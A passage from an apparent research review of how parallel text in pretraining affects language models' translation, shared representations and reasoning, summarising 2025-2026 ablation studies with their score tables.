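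Lin and colleagues found a larger average gain for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters (1.2 points) than for one with 1.7 billion (0.3 points), whereas in the nmT5 experiments the larger model gained less. The two studies used different models, tests and training methods, so neither trend is well established. The BLOOM study also did not include a comparison model trained on the same number of monolingual instructions. Some of BLOOM's improvement may therefore come from instruction training in general, just as monolingual text alone accounted for part of the gain in nmT5.

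In *From Unaligned to Aligned* (2025), researchers trained language models on 5 million tokens of TED talks, varying the number of languages in which each example appeared from 2 to 40. Translation improved steadily with more languages, but accuracy in reasoning and understanding was highest with about 6 to 10 languages and then declined, perhaps because each language received fewer tokens.

### Which general models include parallel text

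A few developers of general models say that they add parallel text to pretraining. Leino and Tiedemann cite Google's PaLM 2 (2023) and Gemma 3 (2025), as well as Poro (2024), a model for Finnish and English. Sentence pairs made up about 8 billion of Poro's trillion training tokens. EuroLLM, a European model released in 2024, was also trained on parallel text. PaLM 2's predecessor, PaLM, had already learned from translations, but Google had not meant to include them.

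Other reports say less about parallel data. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists web documents, code, images and audio but doesn't mention parallel text. It calls the pretraining similar to Gemma 3's, however, so Google may well have kept the sentence pairs used for Gemma 3. Meta's report on Llama 3.1 puts multilingual text at 8 per cent of the training data but does not say how much of that is translated. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 hardly describes the training text. According to Qorib and colleagues, some developers of models like these leave out parallel data.

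The disclosures show that several well-funded teams considered parallel text worth adding, but they are poor evidence of its effect because developers rarely train a second large model without it for comparison. Researchers have made that comparison with smaller models.

### Machine-made parallel text

*How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) notes that human-translated corpora are usually too small for large-scale pretraining. Since 2024, developers have therefore increasingly machine-translated pretraining text. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the largest collections of such translations.

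| Collection | Method | Size |
|---|---|---|
| TransWebEdu (2025) | Educational web pages in English, translated into nine languages | 1.7 trillion tokens |
| FineTranslations (2026) | Web pages in more than 500 languages, translated into English by Gemma 3 | More than 1 trillion tokens |
| MultiSynt/MT (2026) | Pretraining text translated across 36 languages | Trillions or about a trillion tokens |

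TransWebEdu and FineTranslations are each more than twice the size of CCMatrix. The direction of translation affects what a model learns from them. A model trained on TransWebEdu learns German from machine-translated text. In FineTranslations, the German is original web text and the English is machine-translated, so a developer can use the pairs as in back-translation, training a model to produce the original German from the English.

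A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on TransWebEdu matched or beat models such as Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, which were trained on about ten times as much text, on reasoning tests in languages other than English. This does not show that training on the same pages in several languages helped. The English pages were selected for their educational value, and good pages on the same subjects written in German might have worked as well.

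*MuBench* (2025) tested different amounts of machine-made translation pairs with small Chinese and English models. Ten billion tokens improved the results, mainly in Chinese. Forty billion brought little further gain and lowered some scores, including those on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

Machine translation can also lose the information that made a text useful. Preferred Networks' *Building a Strong Japanese Reward Model on PLaMo* describes translating an English test of better and worse answers to the same question. Translating each answer separately removed part of the difference between good and bad answers. Five scoring models all did better on a version that translated the question and its answers together.

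A more general worry is model collapse. In experiments published in *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a model on the output of the one before, and rare words and facts gradually vanished. Yamada argues that human translations will therefore become a premium resource. Developers of translation models, however, filter the output they train on by choosing the best of many drafts, and they mix in text written by people.

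Results so far are also better than Yamada's warning suggests. *Bridging the Linguistic Divide* (Gain, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2025) describes a project in which a language model translated the English part of Europarl into seven languages with little parallel text. Translation systems trained only on this output matched or beat some systems trained on real translations. Yamada's argument is strongest for languages that the available models translate badly, and Google still used human translations for such languages in TranslateGemma.

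### Example translations and grammar books

A language model can also use translations it was never trained on if they are in the prompt. Gain and colleagues describe a method that searches a translation memory for the sentences most similar to the one being translated and adds them to the prompt with their translations. The resulting translations are often better than those of strong neural translation systems. Stasimioti (2026), in *DATAmundi Reports Leading Translation Benchmark Results*, reports that one vendor's commercial software now does the same. Makoto Nagao proposed a similar method in 1984, but it used a thesaurus and rules, rather than a language model, to adapt the stored example.

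Most small languages have no translation memory, but they may have a grammar written by a linguist. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested whether a model could learn a language from one. They chose Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers in Indonesian Papua and is almost absent from the web. The prompt could include passages from a grammar of more than 500 pages, a word list and about 400 sentence pairs. The best model, Claude 2, scored 44.7 chrF into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

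In 2025 Seth Aycock and colleagues tested the grammar's explanations separately from its many Kalamang example sentences with English translations, and found that almost all of the improvement came from the examples. The improvement was therefore little evidence that a model could apply grammatical rules it had just read. They got similar results for Nepali and Guarani. A conventional translation model trained on the sentence pairs did about as well as a language model given the whole book.

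A few hundred or thousand sentence pairs helped translation more than a detailed description of the language did. Grammatical information helped with other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is well formed. The models of the time may have been poor at applying rules spread over hundreds of pages, so better models could get more out of grammatical explanations.

Google's SMOL collection supplies such pairs for languages that have few or none. Professional translators produced about 6 million tokens in more than 100 languages. The developers chose English sentences that covered as many different words as possible, so that a model could learn as much as possible from a small number of translations. TranslateGemma's developers used SMOL and GATITOS, a translated word list in 170 languages. Their main evaluation covered 55 language pairs, most of which have far more text available elsewhere,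 so it gives little idea of how much these two collections contributed.

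## 2025 and 2026: models trained from scratch with and without parallel text

To find out what a model would do if it had never seen a translation, researchers have to train one from scratch and control which translations are in its training data, as in the PaLM ablation of 2023. Training an existing model further on sentence pairs cannot show this, because models such as BLOOM and Llama 2 had very probably already learned from some translations.

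Training models from scratch is expensive. Jiandong Shao and colleagues trained twelve models for *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, and each took 6,144 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor. Training all twelve on one processor would have taken more than eight years. The models in such studies therefore have only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and researchers often train just one model for each condition.

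Qorib and colleagues put the same sentence pairs at different points in the training text, and Leino and Tiedemann varied the share of pairs. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (Zhihong Huang and colleagues) used whole documents with their machine translations. *OPENSEAL* (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, 2026) continued training an existing English model, and in one version replaced the translations with unrelated text. The table gives the main comparison from each study.

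| Study | Parameters and training text | Other languages | Comparison | Translation (BLEU) | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qorib and colleagues, June 2025 | 1.1 billion; 167 billion tokens | Indonesian, Chinese | No pairs, then pairs at the end | English to Indonesian: 2.5, then 35.9 | English reasoning: 50.4, then 49.1 |
| Shao and colleagues, January 2026 | 1.35 billion; 143 billion tokens | French, German, Spanish | All web text, then no bilingual documents, then only parallel ones restored | Average: 22.3, then 9.8, then 20.2 | Reasoning almost unchanged |
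| Nguyen and colleagues, February 2026 | 7 billion; 34.7 billion tokens of further training | Ten, mostly Southeast Asian | Unrelated text, then real translations | From English: 22.0, then 31.1 | Entailment: 46.1, then 45.4 |
| Leino and Tiedemann, March 2026 | 1.4 billion; 200 billion tokens | Finnish | 0, 1, 2 and 5% sentence pairs | Not tested | Shared representations about equal |
| Huang and colleagues, October 2026 | 1.3 billion; 120 billion tokens | French | Unpaired documents, then paired followed by unpaired | Both directions: 19.3, then 34.0 | Understanding: 47.74, then 47.79 |

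### Sentence pairs at different points in training

Qorib and colleagues started from web text that was mostly English, with 0.19 per cent Indonesian and 0.12 per cent Chinese. They replaced about 4.5 billion tokens of this text with sentence pairs. One version of the model got only the Indonesian and Chinese halves of the pairs. Another got both halves, but a random English sentence followed each Indonesian or Chinese one. In the remaining versions, each sentence appeared next to its translation, and each was labelled with the name of its language. The table gives BLEU scores for prompts without example translations.

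| Translations in the training text | English to Indonesian | Indonesian to English | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Indonesian and Chinese halves only | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Both halves, separated | 2.0 | 14.7 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Pairs at the start | 7.4 | 5.6 | 9.6 | 2.7 |
| Pairs throughout | 22.0 | 27.5 | 12.1 | 7.4 |
| Pairs at the end | 35.9 | 35.4 | 9.6 | 10.7 |
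| Pairs at the end, one model per direction | 44.2 | 41.9 | 28.5 | 16.1 |

The model trained on translation pairs throughout and the model trained with those pairs split up used the same sentences and trained for the same length of time. Keeping each sentence beside its translation raised the English-to-Indonesian score from 2.0 to 22.0.

Translation pairs helped least when they came at the start of training. The table's scores come from each model's best checkpoint, but the model that began with pairs completely lost its ability to translate once the pairs ran out. Putting pairs at the end gave the best results, perhaps partly because the model was then tested right after training on them.

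Adding five example translations to the prompt raised the English-to-Chinese score from 9.6 to 32.6 for the model trained with pairs at the end, and from 12.1 to 23.2 for the one trained with pairs throughout. Both models evidently had more ability in Chinese than they had shown without examples. The model trained without pairs stayed at 0.8, so its low score was not just due to a failure to recognise the task.

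A model trained only on English-to-Indonesian pairs at the end of its training scored 44.2 in that direction, close to the 44.6 of a slightly larger NLLB model. From Indonesian to English it scored 0.07, worse than the model trained without pairs. Qorib and colleagues compare this with the "reversal curse", in which language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A. The late pairs seem to have taught the model how to translate in one direction, but not that the paired sentences have the same meaning.

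Many of the pairs were also redundant. When the researchers discarded 71 per cent of the Indonesian pairs and 26 per cent of the Chinese ones as poor translations, the scores with five examples fell by no more than 1.4 points.

### Removing bilingual pages from web text

Sentence pairs made up almost 3 per cent of the text in that experiment. Translations are much rarer in ordinary web text, and Shao and colleagues tested how much these few contribute. They combined 60 billion tokens of English with 60 billion of French, German or Spanish. To find bilingual documents, they estimated the share p of each language in a document and calculated the entropy

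H = −(p₁ × log p₁ + p₂ × log p₂)

H is 0 for a document in one language and highest for an even mixture. Documents with H above 0.1 went to Llama 3.3, a large language model, for closer inspection. With natural logarithms, a document reaches this threshold when about 2 per cent of it is in the second language.

About 2 per cent of all documents were bilingual, and 14 per cent of these, or roughly 0.3 per cent of the whole collection, were parallel. Many of the parallel French–English documents were dictionary pages, Airbnb listings and doctoral theses with abstracts in both languages. Another 72 per cent of the bilingual documents contained what the researchers call code-switching, a broad category that includes forum discussions and articles with foreign quotations or terms. The rest mixed unrelated text, such as an English article with a French notice about Flash Player.

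The next table gives BLEU scores with five example translations in the prompt.

| Direction | All web text | No bilingual documents | Parallel documents restored | Code-switching restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 16.2 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.6 |
| German to English | 24.6 | 14.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| English to Spanish | 17.7 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Spanish to English | 21.4 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 16.0 |
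| English to French | 25.4 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| French to English | 28.6 | 15.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |
| Published average | 22.3 | 9.8 | 20.2 | 12.4 |

(The last three published averages are slightly too low. The six rows give 10.3, 21.2 and 13.8, which does not affect the conclusion.)

Restoring the parallel documents recovered most of the loss in every direction. Shao and colleagues' conclusion that code-switching contributes little holds only for German. Restoring the code-switching documents recovered more than half of the loss in Spanish-to-English translation. There were about five times as many of these as parallel documents, and some may have contained translated words and phrases like those Fu and colleagues found in mC4.

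Part of the loss came from output in the wrong language. In a sample of 1,000 translations from English to German, the model trained on all the web text wrote in German 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 43.6 per cent for the model trained without bilingual documents. The rest of the second model's output mostly repeated the English, even though the prompt contained five examples. When it wrote German, it scored 7.7, compared with 17.4 for the other model. The wrong language and the poorer German each cut the score by about half.

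The poorer German translations usually kept the main point but lost details. For "The students should receive a grant immediately", the model left out "immediately". In another sentence, it translated "kids" as "Familie" (family).

The model trained without bilingual documents probably still learned from some translations. If a website keeps its English and French versions on separate pages, the filter lets both through because each page is in a single language. It also lets through a long English article that gives a few foreign names with their translations. A small model can therefore average 9.8 BLEU with few translations, but it might do worse with none.

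### Whole documents with their translations

Huang and colleagues took English web pages and their French translations from TransWebEdu. In unpaired training, each page and its translation were separate documents and usually ended up far apart. In paired training, one directly followed the other, in either order. The researchers also switched some models from one method to the other for the last 20 billion tokens. The BLEU scores are averages over both translation directions, two tests and two forms of prompt.

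| Tokens | Unpaired | Paired | Paired, then unpaired | Unpaired, then paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 17.8 | 0.2 | 29.5 | 20.2 |
| 120 billion | 19.3 | 14.2 | 34.0 | 22.3 |
| 180 billion | 22.3 | 20.7 | 35.8 | 33.3 |

Paired training alone did worse than unpaired training at all three points. It taught the model to use a translation in the preceding text well, but made it worse at predicting text in one language without one. A final stage of training on unpaired documents corrected this weakness and kept much of the benefit. The same order, paired then unpaired, raised the score for English and Swahili from 9.1 to 13.2, with most of the gain in translation into Swahili.

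The best order seems to contradict the result from Qorib and colleagues, whose model lost its ability to translate when the pairs came first. But that model was then trained on more than 160 billion tokens of mostly English text. Huang's final stage was much shorter and contained as much French as English, so the model was less likely to lose that ability.

The gain of almost 15 points at 120 billion tokens probably overstates the effect of pairing. For the final stage, the researchers restarted the training algorithm and gradually reduced the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters. This usually improves a model, but the models that stayed with one method kept a constant rate, and no model continued with unpaired documents at a falling rate. Comparing the two models that switched methods is fairer because they had the same schedule. The one that started with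 paired documents led by 11.7 points at 120 billion tokens but only 2.5 at 180 billion.

Even these scores depend heavily on the prompt. At 120 billion tokens, the model whose training ended with paired documents scored 9.4 on one English-to-French test when the prompt used the label "French:" and 40.9 when it used "French phrase:". The model whose training ended with unpaired documents scored about 39 with either label. Much of the difference between the two models at that point therefore came from how properly they responded to the request rather than how well they could translate.

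### Shared representations

Leino and Tiedemann studied only their models' internal representations, and a model can represent a sentence and its translation in similar ways but still translate badly. The training text for their four models was 80 per cent English and 20 per cent Finnish. To keep the subject matter constant, they took 5 per cent of every model's text from the parallel corpus, whether or not they presented it as pairs. Even the model with 0 per cent paired text was therefore trained on sentences from that corpus. The experiment tests whether putting translations side by side helps, but does not show what happens without translations.

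None of their five measures tested translation. They plotted the models' internal states for English and Finnish sentences and calculated the similarity of those states in two ways. The more reliable calculation, a form of correlation, peaked at about 0.7 in all four models. They also counted neurons that respond mainly to one language. Out of about 132,000 neurons, the model trained without parallel text had 496 closely tied to Finnish, and the other three had between 398 and 437.

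For the fifth measure, the researchers added a vector to the models' internal states that made them continue an English story in Finnish. Another language model rated the continuations from 1 to 4 for how well they fitted the story. Compared with ordinary Finnish stories, the continuations scored 0.58 points lower for the model trained without pairs and 0.57 points lower for the model trained with 5 per cent. Pairs appeared to help during roughly the first fifth of training, but the model without them caught up.

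Shao and colleagues measured representations as well as translation, and their results help to reconcile the two studies. They checked how often the nearest vector in the other language belonged to the correct translation. Halfway through the network, it did for 93.7 per cent of sentences in the model trained on all the web text and 92.5 per cent in the model trained without bilingual documents. For single words, the figure fell from 68.7 to 55.1 per cent, and in an earlier layer from 40.7 to 19.7 per cent. Leino and Tiedemann mostly compared averages over whole sentences, which would hardly reveal this kind of loss. A model can match sentences about the same thing without matching their individual words, but it needs the word matches to translate.

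Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, followed how a model learns to translate words without deliberately added translations. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on nine languages and tested it on single words about 200 times during training. At first it mostly copied the source word. When asked to translate the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken) into French, it copied the first letters and produced "irréparable". After about 11 billion tokens it began to translate words that share no tokens with their translations, such as those in a different script. By the end, after about 37 billion tokens, it translated 32.1 per cent of the words correctly and was still improving. Some translations remained in its training text and may have contributed to this result.

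Models trained on only one language provide the clearest evidence that similar representations can arise without translations. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared separately trained models for nine languages. The non-English training text contained at most 0.1 per cent English. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between two models' states averaged 0.70 when they processed translations of the same sentences and 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the sentences. Similarity was higher for related languages and for models trained on more text.

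Zhou and colleagues then calculated a rotation that lined up the states of an English model with those of a German one. When they inserted a rotated English state into the German model while it was completing a sentence about a capital city, the German model gave the English model's answer in most cases. This supports Balashov's idea that separate texts lead to similar representations. However, the researchers needed parallel sentences to calculate the rotation, because nothing in the models' training connected English words with German ones.

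Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported contrary evidence in *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens of English and only 600 million of Chinese. When they replaced all documents that mixed the two languages, a measure of shared representations fell from 0.66 to 0.43, and average accuracy on two Chinese tests fell from 37.9 to 32.8 per cent.

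The replacement affected about half of the Chinese documents. Many of these mention foreign companies or technical terms, so the new documents probably also differed in subject, and the control model did not rule this out. The results also do not favour translations in particular, since sentences followed by their translation helped least of the four kinds of mixed text that Wang and colleagues tested separately.

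Shao and colleagues had plenty of text in languages that all use the Latin alphabet. Mixed text may still matter more when a language has little text or its own script. In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) used a language model to add code-switching to 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese. This made the small models' representations of the languages more similar, especially across scripts, and the effect lasted through later training on monolingual documents.

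### Reasoning and understanding

Translations had much less effect on tests where a model chooses an answer in one language. In Shao and colleagues' French models, removing the bilingual documents changed accuracy on entailment from 44.6 to 44.0 per cent, where guessing would score 33. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, accuracy went from 38.0 to 38.5 per cent, and guessing would score 25.

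Little can be learned from the other tests because the models were too weak for them. On German science questions with about four answers each, the model trained on all the web text scored 22.9 per cent and the one trained without bilingual documents scored 24.1 per cent, both close to the roughly 25 per cent expected from guessing. A larger model that could answer these questions might conceivably score lower if trained without bilingual documents.

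Removing bilingual documents from the training data lowered question-answering scores only when the task involved translation. In one test, where the passage was in one language and the question and answer were in another, the share of exact answers fell from 30.4 to 27.5 per cent. Adding back the parallel documents raised it to 31.7 per cent. In a second test, where the model could copy the answer from the passage, the score was slightly higher without bilingual documents (23.2 per cent) than with them (21.7 per cent).

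Huang and colleagues also found small differences for English and French. Compared with unpaired training, starting with paired documents raised the average understanding score by 0.9 points at 80 billion tokens, 0.05 at 120 billion and 0.4 at 180 billion. The gain on Swahili tests was larger, from 45.7 to 47.7 per cent, which fits the earlier finding that pairs help most where other resources are scarce. But the falling learning rate may account for some of these gains too.

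Qorib and colleagues are more positive about reasoning. Their model with pairs at the end of training scored 56.1 per cent on Indonesian tests, while models that had learned only from Chinese pairs scored about 50, the score expected from guessing between two answers. However, those models had seen hardly any Indonesian, so the comparison mainly shows the value of Indonesian text. When the same sentences appeared throughout training, placing them in pairs instead of separating them raised the English reasoning score from 50.6 to 51.3 per cent. It also improved the Indonesian results but made little difference to the Chinese ones.

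### Whether scattered translations teach anything

Balashov's global learning relies on related texts scattered across the training data. The extreme case is a text and its translation that never appear together, because their content is identical. If a model can learn to translate from scattered related texts, it should be able to learn from such pairs.

Qorib and colleagues' results with separated pairs were mixed. Adding the English halves raised the Indonesian-to-English score from 5.9 to 14.7, but brought no gain in the opposite direction and less than a point from Chinese to English. The arrangement may also have helped by teaching the model to answer Indonesian with English, because an English sentence always followed the Indonesian one. Five examples in the prompt also show which language to use, and with them the Indonesian-to-English gap narrowed, with scores of 13.9 with the English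 halves and 9.8 without. From Chinese to English, the separated pairs did worse with five examples, scoring 2.7 compared with 4.3.

Huang's unpaired training is a test on a much larger scale, since every French page had an English original somewhere in the collection. The model's average score rose from 2.0 after 20 billion tokens to 22.4 after 200 billion. Huang and colleagues did not train a comparison model on unrelated French and English pages, but Shao's model without bilingual documents is a rough substitute because it was nearly the same size and was evaluated on the same WMT 2014 test.

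| Training text | Tokens | English to French (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Web text without bilingual documents | 143 billion | 12.1 |
| Every page also present in translation, unpaired | 120 billion | 15.4 |
| Every page also present in translation, unpaired | 180 billion | 17.3 |
| Ordinary web text, about 0.4% parallel documents | 143 billion | 25.4 |

The prompts and web pages differed, and the French in Huang's experiment was machine-translated, so a gap of 3 to 5 points may not mean much. But the model appears to have learned less from a complete set of scattered translations than from a tiny share of documents in which the two languages appeared together.

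Qorib and colleagues found a similar pattern for single words in ordinary web text. They split the words in two translation tests by whether each had ever appeared within 2,048 tokens of its translation in the training text. Among words of similar frequency, those that had appeared near their translations were translated correctly more often. These words may be easier for other reasons, such as many being names, but the result agrees with the experiments on whole sentences. Learning to translate seems to depend mostly on what Balashov calls local learning, while separate texts are enough to produce much of the similarity between representations.

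### Single runs, few languages and small models

Qorib and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and a second training run could give different results by chance. A difference of 20 BLEU points is very unlikely to disappear, but a difference of one or two points on a reasoning test could. When Shao's French model was trained without bilingual documents, its accuracy at working out what pronouns refer to rose from 61.5 to 66.3 per cent. The French version of this test has only 83 questions, so the rise amounts to four more correct answers. Translation scores can also vary greatly during a single run. The score of Huang's model trained with paired documents fell to 0.2 at 80 billion tokens, rose to 20.7 at 180 billion and was below 10 again at 200 billion.

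The studies that trained models from scratch and tested translation cover six languages besides English. Of these, only Swahili has little text of its own, and Huang's model learned it from machine translations of English pages. For most of the world's languages, nobody has tested how well a model translates when its training text contains no translations.

It is also unclear how the results change with model size. In the PaLM ablation, the 8-billion-parameter model lost much less than the 1-billion-parameter one. Nguyen and colleagues provide some evidence that pairs still help at a similar size. They further trained OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter English model, on sentence pairs in ten languages, including Thai, Tamil and Chinese. When they replaced the non-English half of each pair with unrelated text in the same language, the score for translation from English fell from 31.1 to 22.0, and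 the score for translation into English fell from 38.0 to 23.2. Accuracy on entailment and on questions about cause and effect did not change significantly. Accuracy on recognising paraphrases, which also requires comparing the meaning of two sentences, fell from 64.7 to 62.5 per cent.

Comparing real pairs with mismatched ones exaggerates the value of the real pairs, because the mismatched data presented unrelated sentences as translations. The model trained on mismatched pairs did worse than one that Nguyen and colleagues trained on monolingual text in the same languages, which scored 24.2 from English and 30.2 into English. Training on real pairs raised those scores by about 7 and 8 points. However, OLMo 2 had learned mainly from English, so the pairs were also its introduction to most of the new languages. The experiment does not show how much a model of this size would gain from pairs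 if it had already been trained on plenty of text in both languages.
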